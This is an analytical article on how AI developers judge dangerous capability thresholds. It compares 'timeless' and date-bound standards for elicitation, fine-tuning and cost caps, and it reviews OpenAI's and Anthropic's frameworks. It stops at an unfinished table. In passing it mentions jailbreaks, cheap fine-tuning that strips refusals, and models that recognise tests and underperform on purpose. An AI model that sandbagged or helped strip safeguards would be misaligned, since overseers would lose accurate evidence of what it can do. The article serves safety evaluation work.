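# Timeless and time-indexed standards for dangerous capability thresholds in AI

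## Capability thresholds and why dates matter to them

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model requires stronger safeguards. The ability might be helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human direction. Developers of the most advanced models publish these thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, and test their models against them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most frameworks cover cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour by models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The frameworks remain largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

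A model's measured ability depends on how testers prompt it, what tools they give it and whether they train it further. People keep finding better ways to do these things after a test, so the same model may fail in January and pass in October. A threshold therefore has to specify whether a model counts as dangerous if anyone could ever draw the ability out of it, or only if someone could do so now.

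### What a threshold triggers

Regulators and companies could base thresholds on something other than capability. The EU AI Act uses training computation, and puts stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Computation is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to danger. Aviation regulators in the United States limit risk directly, by saying that failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate risk from AI that reliably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

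Developers write down in advance how they will respond if a model crosses a threshold, an arrangement known as an "if-then commitment". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human involvement. Critical models need safeguards even during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,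 Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Meta does not release models it rates "high" and stops developing those it rates "critical". Amazon allows public deployment of a model over its threshold if the company has taken appropriate measures against the risk.

### From a test score to a verdict

No test measures "meaningful help to a novice" directly, so developers use proxies. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the real threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. It judges the evidence as a whole, including the scores and how sound the tests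 were, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and correspond closely to the threat in question, and experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether the model is over it. Disagreement does much less harm during test design than after the results are in.

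A developer can also reach a verdict in stages. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. It had not classified the model as Critical, but it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first it had classified as Critical. OpenAI attributed the change to more evidence and further evaluations, which does not necessarily mean that anyone had found a better way to elicit the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers had similar doubts in 2025 and strengthened their safeguards before they had a firm answer.

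### Elicitation

Elicitation is any effort to make a model show what it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the system under test (its architecture, parameters and version) from the conditions of the test, such as the tools available and the computation allowed. A score depends on both, so quoting it as a property of the model alone leaves out the test conditions.

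The easiest form of elicitation is prompting, which includes rewording the request, adding worked examples, and asking the model to reason step by step. Testers can also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They can use more computation on each task by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling many answers. Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training the finished model further on a comparatively small set of data, such as solved examples of the task.

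Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a tester who gets a refusal learns little about whether the model could have complied. Many testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without that training. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a test that stops at the refusal understates what people could obtain, because even those with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) or basic fine-tuning.

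The methods outsiders can use depend on who holds the weights, the learned parameters that make up the model. If the developer hosts the model, users can write prompts and build scaffolds, but they can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that as a service. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware and the skill can fine-tune the model however they like. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that published or leaked weights give attackers essentially the same access to the model as the testers have.

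### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking problems, it can solve at least that share of problems of that kind. Failing the other 40% does not show that it lacks the ability to solve them, because it might succeed under a different method of elicitation. Running the same test more carefully does not resolve this uncertainty.

A model's test results can fall far below what it is capable of. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then built a new scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. The case is old and unusually dramatic, and Barnett and Thiergart note that other benchmarks show steadier gains. But a developer with a threshold at 50% would have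 wrongly cleared this model on the first result. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best possible method, so they cannot tell how much their results understate a model's capability.

A lower bound applies only to the tasks in the test, and real attacks may be harder or easier than those tasks. It also fails if the answers were in the model's training data, because the model may then be recalling solutions it could not have worked out. A model may also recognise the test and deliberately underperform, in which case the result understates its ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concludes that policymakers should read results as lower bounds and keep a safety margin between the measured ability and the threshold to allow for what testers missed.

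### The two standards

Let P(M, e) be the success rate of model M on a fixed set of tasks under elicitation method e, and let T be the threshold score.

Under the **timeless standard**, M is over the threshold if P(M, e) ≥ T for some method e available now or at any later date.

Under a **time-indexed standard**, a model M is over the threshold for actor a at date t if, at that date, the actor can use, within a budget b, some method e for which P(M, e) ≥ T. The verdict expires after an assessment window w, and the model must then be retested.

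The budget covers money, computation and skill. The actor is usually a person or group, such as a lone criminal or a state. For risks from a model acting on its own, the actor is the model itself. This makes the standard much harder to apply because, as Barnett and Thiergart warn, the model might use abilities that human testers failed to elicit.

A model that is over the threshold on the time-indexed standard is also over it on the timeless one, because any method that somebody can use today is a method that somebody can use at some time. The two standards can therefore disagree only when a model is over on the timeless standard and under on the time-indexed one. One successful method proves "over" on the timeless standard, but it proves "over" on the time-indexed standard only if the actor in question could use it at that date and within the budget. No amount of testing can establish "under"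 on the timeless standard, because that is a claim about every method anyone will ever devise. On the time-indexed standard, "under" is a claim about a particular actor and date, which testers can at least support by trying harder than that actor would. That verdict lapses when the period it covers ends, and the model then has no verdict until the next test.

Both names are descriptive labels rather than established terms. Frameworks rarely specify which standard they use, and some don't even specify whose efforts the tests should match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks on this point because the developer's framework lists elicitation methods such as fine-tuning and tool use without connecting them to what likely attackers would do. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to naming the options. It suggests that testers leave a margin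 for better techniques, treat results as valid for a limited time, or do both. An expiry date fits the time-indexed standard, while a margin for future techniques moves part of the way towards the timeless one. Most compromises between the two standards combine a margin with an expiry date.

### An invented example

A hypothetical model is judged against a threshold T of 50%. At release, it scores 20% with plain prompts and 35% with the best scaffold then available. Nine months later, someone publishes a better scaffold, and the unchanged model scores 55%. Costly fine-tuning, which was already possible at release, would raise its score to 80%.

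| Who is trying | Timeless | Time-indexed, at release | Time-indexed, from month nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User of a hosted model, with no fine-tuning on offer | Over | Under (35%) | Over (55%) |
| Well-funded group with open weights | Over | Over (80%) | Over (80%) |
| Lone user with open weights who cannot afford the fine-tuning | Over | Under (35%) | Over (55%) |

The timeless verdict is the same in every row because it does not depend on the actor. A tester who pays for the fine-tuning sees 80% and knows the answer on the first day. If fine-tuning did not work on this model, the timeless verdict would still be "over" from the day of release because of a scaffold that did not yet exist, and for nine months nobody could have shown that the verdict was correct.

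Under the time-indexed standard, the length of the window matters a good deal. With a six-month window, the developer of the hosted model tests at release and again at month six, gets 35% both times, and issues a verdict that stays in force until month twelve. That verdict is wrong from month nine, when the new scaffold appears. A three-month window would put a test at month nine but would require twice as many tests. The developer could also watch for new scaffolds and retest whenever a good one comes out.

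The first row applies only while the weights stay where they are. If a state steals them, the hosted model moves to the second row on the day of the theft. The third row can also change, because what a lone user can do with an open model may depend on what better-funded groups share. Once any well-funded group fine-tunes the model and posts the result, the lone user can pay almost nothing to download a copy that scores 80%.

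### Three things that change with time

Only the methods change in the example, but in practice the model and its surroundings change too. People who call a verdict "out of date" may be referring to any of these changes.

New elicitation methods add to the ways of drawing capabilities out of a model, even when the model itself stays the same. A developer can also expand what outsiders can do with the model, without any new method, by offering fine-tuning or publishing the weights. OpenAI treats either step as grounds for testing again.

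The model itself changes when the developer updates it or when someone makes a smaller or specialised version of it. The old score may not apply to the new model.

The meaning of a given score changes as the world's tools and defences change. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes each actor as standing on a ladder below a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. Money, expertise and materials are rungs the actor already has, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore matter a great deal to a trained expert and hardly at all to a novice who has no laboratory. On this picture, better ordinary software would give everyone more rungs without the model, and stronger defences would raise the gate. Either change would be a reason to reconsider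 T, even if P(M, e) stayed the same for every e.

The timeless and time-indexed standards disagree only about which methods count. A developer could count every method that will ever exist and still revise the threshold T each year as defences improve, or count only today's methods and keep T fixed.

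## The case for counting any capability that could ever be elicited

A model's weights are a file, so anyone with a copy can keep trying new elicitation methods on it for years after the developer has finished testing. This is the main reason to count what the model could do with methods that nobody has invented yet.

### The persistence argument

Let C(M, t) be the best score that any elicitation method known at date t gets from model M. People rarely forget a published method, so the set of known methods grows, and C(M, t) can rise but can't fall. A perfect test on release day would measure C(M, t) only for that day. Anyone who still has the weights ten years later will be able to get the score C(M, t) has reached by then.

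There are also far more users than testers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once a developer publishes weights, only the size of the community able to fine-tune them limits the number of derivative models (models made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the original). Suppose any one group has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of finding a method that takes a given model over the threshold. Ten teams of testers would have about a 1% chance of finding such a method within a year, while five thousand groups of users would have a more than 99% chance. These numbers are invented, and they favor the argument, because real groups try many of the same things and most of them aren't looking for dangerous abilities. But only one group needs to succeed if it publishes its method.

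This matters more because developers can't always act on a late discovery. A developer that hosts its model can add safeguards or withdraw it. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they may not notice a problem right away. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall every copy or make sure every copy gets a safety update, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The same is true of stolen weights. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue that safety measures should take into account that model parameters may eventually become generally accessible. They cite Meta's Llama, which leaked even though Meta had restricted access.

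If a model's weights persist, elicitation methods improve, and nobody can undo a release or theft, then the harm the model can enable over its life depends on the highest capability anyone will ever elicit from it. The developer has to judge that capability before the weights spread, because a correct judgment afterward may change nothing.

Most of this is hard to dispute, but the last step is weaker than the others. The highest ability that anyone could elicit from a model limits the harm it can do, but the amount of harm also depends on when somebody elicits that ability and what else is available by then. If it takes fifteen years to elicit an ability from an old model, and every free model by then has it from the start, the old model has added very little. So the argument is strongest for abilities that people might elicit within a few years of release, while the model is still near the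 frontier.

Another argument for the timeless standard appeals to what people mean by "capability". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Likewise, when a better prompt raises a model's score, it seems natural to conclude that the model had the ability all along. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people in machine learning work with a definition like this, on which a model can do something if there are some conditions under which it does so reliably. This is close to the timeless standard, with "conditions" in place of elicitation methods. Harding and Sharadin think the definition is incomplete, and they treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so fine-tuning is not one of their conditions.

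### Who presses for the most capable version

People who ask for tougher tests generally want something more limited than the timeless standard. Steven Adler, who previously led dangerous capabilities testing for OpenAI, according to Lawfare, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies leave out an important kind of test. He wants them to train and test special versions of each model to show how far someone could push a particular dangerous ability, such as designing new bioweapons. When he wrote, only OpenAI had committed to this, and he could not tell from its public reports whether it was following through. For companies that can't or won't do it, he proposes intermediate improvements.

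Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled in a comment on Adler's post that he had given a warning in 2022, when his team was starting work on dangerous capability evaluations. He had said the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it, and colleagues had assured him that it would. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad that it still wasn't the norm. His comment doesn't explain why weak tests would be worse than none, but presumably a low score may falsely reassure a company and lead it to release a model, whereas without a test it would know that it didn't know what the model could do.

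Another commenter pointed out that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet on the day of release, because people keep building better scaffolds and specialised versions. This is the persistence argument, and it is a problem for Adler's proposal because a company can't test a version that nobody has made. A reply accepted the point but added that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those.

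Adler and Kokotajlo ask for fine-tuning that a company could do now. Neither claims that a model is dangerous just because some amount of training could eventually make it so. Barnett and Thiergart, who are more pessimistic than most about what tests can establish, also accept a limit for misuse. They say testers need to consider only what humans can elicit, not the model's full potential. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* also calls for testing a version that already exists, the model without its safeguards. It recommends this even if attackers are very unlikely to get past the safeguards, so that people can prepare for the worst case.

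### With no limit, almost every model is over

The timeless standard counts methods at any cost, and this turns out to be a serious problem.

Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters differ only in the amount of training. If two networks have the same architecture, unlimited training could in principle give either one the other's parameters, even if one is a frontier model and the other is filled with random numbers. The best score that unlimited training can reach is therefore the same for both, so both networks must get the same rating under the timeless standard. The standard can still separate networks by size, because a very small network may have no room for the ability. But it can't separate them by what they have learned, which is what a capability test is supposed to measure.

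Banning fine-tuning and allowing only prompts does not solve the problem. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) shows that a language model can in principle run any computer program if given the right input. The paper uses a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that reads the first symbols of a string, looks up a rule, writes one or two symbols at the end, and moves along. One such system, with 1,857 rules, can simulate any other computer. A language model that follows all of these rules correctly can therefore do the same, as long as it can keep writing to a string of unlimited length.

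Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a model whose weights Meta has published, followed every rule once an automated search had found a suitable system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the input). Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had earlier obtained the same kind of result from Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, using 2,027 rules. Both models had been trained extensively, but Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random parameters. They trained only a codebook, which translates the symbols of the Lag system into inputs for the network and translates the network's outputs back into symbols. Above a minimum size, which varied with the architecture, the untrained networks could also follow every rule.

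(A related proof, in *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), is sometimes easy to over-read. It establishes that there exists one finite transformer, the usual architecture for language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. That is a claim about a network someone could construct, and it does not cover every network that people already use.)

If a model is over the threshold whenever *some* method could get it there, almost any network is over almost any threshold. A frontier model is itself a program, so somebody could in principle encode one as the input to an untrained network and have the network execute it. But this person would already need to have the dangerous program, and the network would only give them an extremely slow way to run it.

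One way to repair the timeless standard is to exclude elicitation methods that solve the task for the model. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gets the right answer without adding anything. Their test is to change 23 to 24 and see whether the answer changes too. This test rules out prompts that contain the solution, and a sensible timeless standard should adopt something like it. It does not rule out unlimited training, because a network trained from scratch until it can add really does add.

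Testing could never show that a model is under a capability threshold on the timeless standard, and the results above imply that almost no model is. Developers can sometimes argue from how a model works instead of from its scores. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the deliberately trivial example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose architecture and training data are enough to show that it can't process audio. But this argument applies only to GPT-2 as it stands. With unlimited effort, someone could write out a sound wave as a string of numbers and train the model to interpret it.

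A safety margin does not help either, because it is only useful if some models are comfortably below the threshold, and hardly any are under the unlimited standard. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin because it is difficult to rule out that later advances in scaffolding will make AI systems dangerous, which is reasonable advice about uncertain future methods.

### Putting a limit on the cost

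Defenders of the timeless standard can reply that any sensible version of it limits the resources used for elicitation. Under such a version, a model is over the threshold if some method can elicit the dangerous capability with less than a stated amount of money, computation or data.

Lewandowski and colleagues give a reason to expect a cap to work. They conclude that training changes a network's "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find an input that produces the behaviour they want, but not which programs the network can run. If so, the effort needed to elicit a behaviour is the right thing to measure, because trained and random networks differ in how accessible their behaviours are. Harding and Sharadin take a similar view of fine-tuning. They argue that if a model needs very little computation to learn a task, compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence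 that it could already do the task. They suggest the computation required as a natural measure of how hard an ability is to elicit.

In the invented example below, four models all fail the threshold test at release. Training a new model from scratch to pass the test would cost $60 million. Model D is distilled, which means its developer trained it cheaply on the outputs of a larger model.

| Model | Original training cost | Cheapest way to reach the threshold | No cap | Cap of 1% of the model's own training cost | Cap of $1 million |
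| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $60 million | Over | Under | Under |
| B | $100 million | $30 million | Over | Under | Under |
| C | $100 million | $400,000 | Over | Over | Over |
| D | $2 million | $100,000 | Over | Under | Over |

Without a cap, the standard classifies all four the same way. With either cap, it separates C from A and B. This seems right because an attacker who starts from A saves nothing over starting from scratch, while one who starts from C saves more than 99% of the cost.

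The two caps give different results for D. Reaching the threshold with D costs 5% of its training cost, which is over the 1% cap, so D passes. Yet D is the cheapest of the four for an attacker to use. A cap set as a share of the model's own training cost, which Anthropic once used at 1%, is therefore too lenient towards models that were cheap to make. Henderson and colleagues suggest a better yardstick, which compares the cost of adapting a model to a harmful task with the cost of starting from scratch. They want adapting a model to be so costly that an attacker would rather start from scratch. One percent of the cost of starting from scratch is $600,000 here. C and D can both reach the threshold for less than that, so neither passes.

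Henderson and colleagues also treat data as a separate constraint, because an attacker may have few examples of the harmful task and find it expensive to collect more. A standard could therefore cap the number of examples instead of the money spent. A model that learns a task from two hundred examples probably had most of what it needed beforehand. Removing a model's refusals would fall within any plausible cap, since it takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computation, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. But a data cap doesn't work well alone. An automated search for prompts can use a huge amount of computation and very little data, so the standard needs a limit on computation too. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that testers have no examples to train on for abilities beyond those of any human. Testers might then pass a model only because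 they couldn't run the test.

Another reply is to apply the strict standard only to irreversible decisions, chiefly publishing a model's weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to estimate, before they train an open-weight model, how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards, because they can't revise their design choices once it is public. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a worst-case test in which OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss for harmful tasks. On average, the fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's o3.

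It makes sense to demand more before an irreversible step, but the objection that the unlimited standard fits every model still applies. Under that standard, a rule against publishing any model over the threshold would forbid publishing almost any model. OpenAI's test avoided this problem only because it was limited to what OpenAI's own fine-tuning could achieve. A developer who applies the rule only to irreversible decisions still has to choose a limit on how much elicitation to count.

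### Whether falling costs bring the date back

A fixed cap in dollars still depends on time, because the cost of reaching the threshold changes. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways fine-tuning becomes cheaper. With a technique called LoRA, researchers could fine-tune GPT-3 while training about ten thousand times fewer parameters, apparently with no loss of performance. The cost falls by less than that, because the rest of the model still has to run. Combining LoRA with storing the parameters at lower precision reduced the memory required for fine-tuning about 15-fold. Synthetic data may reduce the cost of collecting examples, although researchers disagreed in 2023 about how well it worked.

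If the cost of every route to the threshold halves each year, a model whose cheapest route costs c today will count as over the threshold, under a cap of B, after log₂(c / B) years. For model B in the table, with a route costing $30 million and a cap of $1 million, this is just under five years. For model A, which gives an attacker no head start, it is just under six. By then anyone can train a new network to pass the test for $1 million, so after a delay of a few years the capped standard applies to every sufficiently large network, just as the unlimited one did.

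Anyone who wants a cap in dollars therefore has to say which costs count. If future costs count, the standard is timeless, but as long as costs keep falling, it fails to separate models, just as the unlimited standard did. If only today's costs count, the standard separates models properly, but it is now a time-indexed standard with a budget, and its results go out of date. A cap on computation has the same problem, though it develops more slowly, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed even though cheaper chips don't.

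The result is independent of the date only if the cap falls along with the costs. Suppose the cap is 1% of what it would cost to train a comparable model from scratch *today*, instead of what it cost the original developer. If training and fine-tuning get cheaper at the same rate, the ratio between their costs stays fixed, so model C stays over and model B stays under.

One difficulty with this is that training and fine-tuning may not get cheaper at the same rate. LoRA, for example, mostly helps people adapt existing models, and a new scaffold can raise a model's score without any training. Suppose the cheapest way to elicit the capability from model B starts at half the cost of training from scratch. If the cost of elicitation halves every year and that of training from scratch halves every two years, elicitation will fall below 1% of the cost of training after a little over eleven years.

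The other difficulty is that a relative cap measures how much the model helps compared with starting from nothing, not how many people can afford that help. Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning will on balance lead more people to attempt harm, and that methods for sharing the cost among many contributors reduce each contributor's cost further. When the cheapest way to make model C dangerous falls from $400,000 to $4,000, the result under a relative cap may not change, even though far more people can pay for it.

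## The case for judging by what can be elicited now

A cost cap keeps separating dangerous models from harmless ones only if someone keeps adjusting it to current prices. People who start from the timeless standard therefore have to consider dates anyway, whereas the time-indexed standard includes the date from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written roughly time-indexed rules, although the rules differ a lot in their time horizon and in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

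### Why a dated verdict is useful

Judging a model by what can be elicited now is attractive mainly because people can check the result. Suppose a developer claims that a criminal group with $100,000 could not use its model to break into a hospital network this year. The developer can give a skilled team $200,000 and the best available scaffolds, and see whether the team can break into a copy of such a network. If the team fails, that doesn't prove the claim, but it is decent evidence. Nobody can run the same test with methods that won't be invented until 2035.

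Testers can also use easier tasks to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets one threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic treated a model as below this threshold if it could not do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks on its own. This inference is sensible over a few months, because a model that fails the easier tasks with today's methods would have to improve a lot to do the harder work, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do with the methods of the next decade.

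A dated verdict also stays closer to the harm. An attack next month requires someone who has a working method next month. Imagine two hosted models, one that a novice can push over the threshold with a free scaffold, and one that would need a technique nobody has thought of yet. The timeless standard puts both in the same class. A company with one security team should obviously protect the first one first, and by the time anyone invents the technique for the second, the company may have withdrawn it. (This works only while the company controls the weights.)

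Safeguards take substantial staff and computation, which makes the distinction matter more. Anthropic expected its stronger security standard, meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers from stealing model weights, to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computation used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI requires this monitoring when it trains or tests models with tools, if the models are at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, which it suspected of Critical cyber capability, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. If every model counted as Critical, OpenAI would have to apply its full safeguards everywhere, and would presumably come under pressure to adopt weaker ones that use fewer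 resources.

Finally, repeated testing can expose mistaken forecasts. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to forecast informally how much its test results would improve by the next round of testing, and it could then compare the forecast with the new results. A forecast about every method anyone will ever devise has no set date when it can be checked like this.

Astra shows how quickly a developer can revise a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded after a few days of new test results that it could not rule out Critical capability. It reached a firm verdict 25 days after announcing this. But OpenAI was still developing Astra and testing it intensively, so the episode is weaker evidence that developers will catch mistakes about models they released a year ago and have mostly stopped studying.

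### OpenAI's rules

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the attackers it expects could extract from a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". They adapt their other methods to the access OpenAI expects attackers to have, so they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. In the earlier notation, the actor *a* is at the high end of the attackers OpenAI expects, the date *t* is the day of the test, and the methods *e* depend on how OpenAI releases the model.

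OpenAI does not expect attackers to have the weights of a hosted model. Because of the word "expected", the framework therefore doesn't clearly require testers to fine-tune such a model for harmful tasks. If someone then steals the weights, they will have a kind of access that the test didn't cover.

OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. It commits to allowing for this uncertainty, watching for new techniques, and "reassess[ing] our evaluations as needed". This last commitment does not clearly cover models already in use, since it could mean only updating the tests for the next model. The framework applies to new or updated deployments, and its examples are all OpenAI's own actions, such as releasing a new frontier model, switching on fine-tuning, or publishing weights. They do not include an outsider publishing a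 new scaffold. In the earlier invented example, where a scaffold published in month nine takes an unchanged model from 35% to 55%, these rules would not clearly require a retest.

The rules also let the Safety Advisory Group pass a model without deeper tests if its scores stay below the indicative thresholds. OpenAI is stricter about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by the model. It may respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or by replacing the measured score with a conservative upper bound.

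This framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI appears to still be using it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate legal framework that described the older document as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the older document in August. But OpenAI was still using the old levels in November, when it rated another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

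OpenAI's newer legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its obligations in California and the European Union, and has the same lower-bound principle with a more definite schedule. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the European rules.

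The exception for unchanged capabilities is hard to interpret. If a capability belongs to the weights, the report on an unchanged model never needs updating, however much better people get at using the model. If a capability is whatever people can currently elicit, OpenAI has to look at new methods before it can know whether the exception applies. The reasons it gives for updating a report early, which are further training, riskier uses of the model, and serious incidents, don't settle the question.

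Another provision is more promising. When OpenAI accepts the risk from a model, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. For instance, it could record that the verdict lapses if a public scaffold improves scores on some hacking test by more than ten points. That would give OpenAI something specific to watch for, but the framework doesn't require conditions this precise.

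### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic went further in 2025 by passing a model only if it could show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements, such as scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, improve a finished model without repeating its main training. Anthropic counted an enhancement as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure.

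To pass a model, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways for people to misuse the model. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that bad test design did not explain the low scores. Its researchers had to try to elicit useful results with enough resources to represent realistic attackers, assuming that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible. It also had to informally forecast how much capability further training and better elicitation would add before the next round.

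The forecast makes this rule different from OpenAI's. Let E(t) be the methods that realistic attackers can use at date *t*, and let *w* be the time until the next test. Then the two rules for passing a model are roughly:

- **OpenAI (2025):** P(M, e) < T for every *e* in E(t).
- **Anthropic (2025):** P(M, e) < T for every *e* that Anthropic expects to be in E(t + w).

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standards are both time-indexed, but Anthropic bases its verdict on a forecast that runs to the end of the assessment window. If the forecast is right, the verdict will still be correct on the window's last day. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, so in practice it may also look ahead, but its framework doesn't specify how far.

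Anthropic also had a clearer rule about when to test again. A new or existing model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through one. A model qualified if its performance on relevant tests indicated a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, or if six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted these methods in calendar months because it had no good way to measure how much they had improved, so the passage of time alone could trigger a retest.

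The two triggers are not combined, however. A new model with three times the effective compute, released five months after the last full assessment, would have met neither condition and skipped the full assessment, even though the model and the methods had both improved a good deal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order one.

The most important part of the 2025 policy was its rule for when Anthropic could not show that a model was below a capability threshold. Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had reached the threshold, upgrade its safeguards, and check that it had not also reached the next one. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this long before it had positive evidence of danger. The rule put the burden of proof on the developer. If tests were broken or staff ran out of time, the model got stronger safeguards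 by default, whereas it could pass under OpenAI's rules.

Some of this is no longer in the policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from July. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the risks as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication and includes every model publicly available on that date. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

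In one way, this is a purely time-indexed standard. Each report is dated, the next is due within six months, and old models stay in scope for as long as Anthropic offers them. Anthropic must also review its decisions to use certain new models internally between reports, and say whether those decisions still seem reasonable given what it has learned since.

But the policy no longer specifies elicitation methods or how strong an attacker the testers should imitate. A report must give evidence about each model's capabilities, but that evidence need not be new, so Anthropic could apparently cite the tests it ran at release. The policy also drops the rule that a model counts as over a threshold if Anthropic fails to show that it is under. Anthropic instead discusses whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment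 is adequate. Anthropic still recommends that all developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but says it cannot promise to do so alone. It does commit to requiring such an argument, and to delaying if necessary, when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research.

Anthropic says the field moves too fast to specify evaluations in advance. It gave a similar reason in 2024, that particular methods go out of date, when it made an earlier version of the policy less specific and dropped its numerical buffer. This is true, and a policy that listed the best scaffolds of 2023 would be useless now. But a rule can require the best methods available at the time without naming them, as OpenAI's does, so the pace of change doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the requirement to match realistic attackers.

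| Rules | Whose methods count | Date of the verdict | When the company looks again | If the evidence is inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
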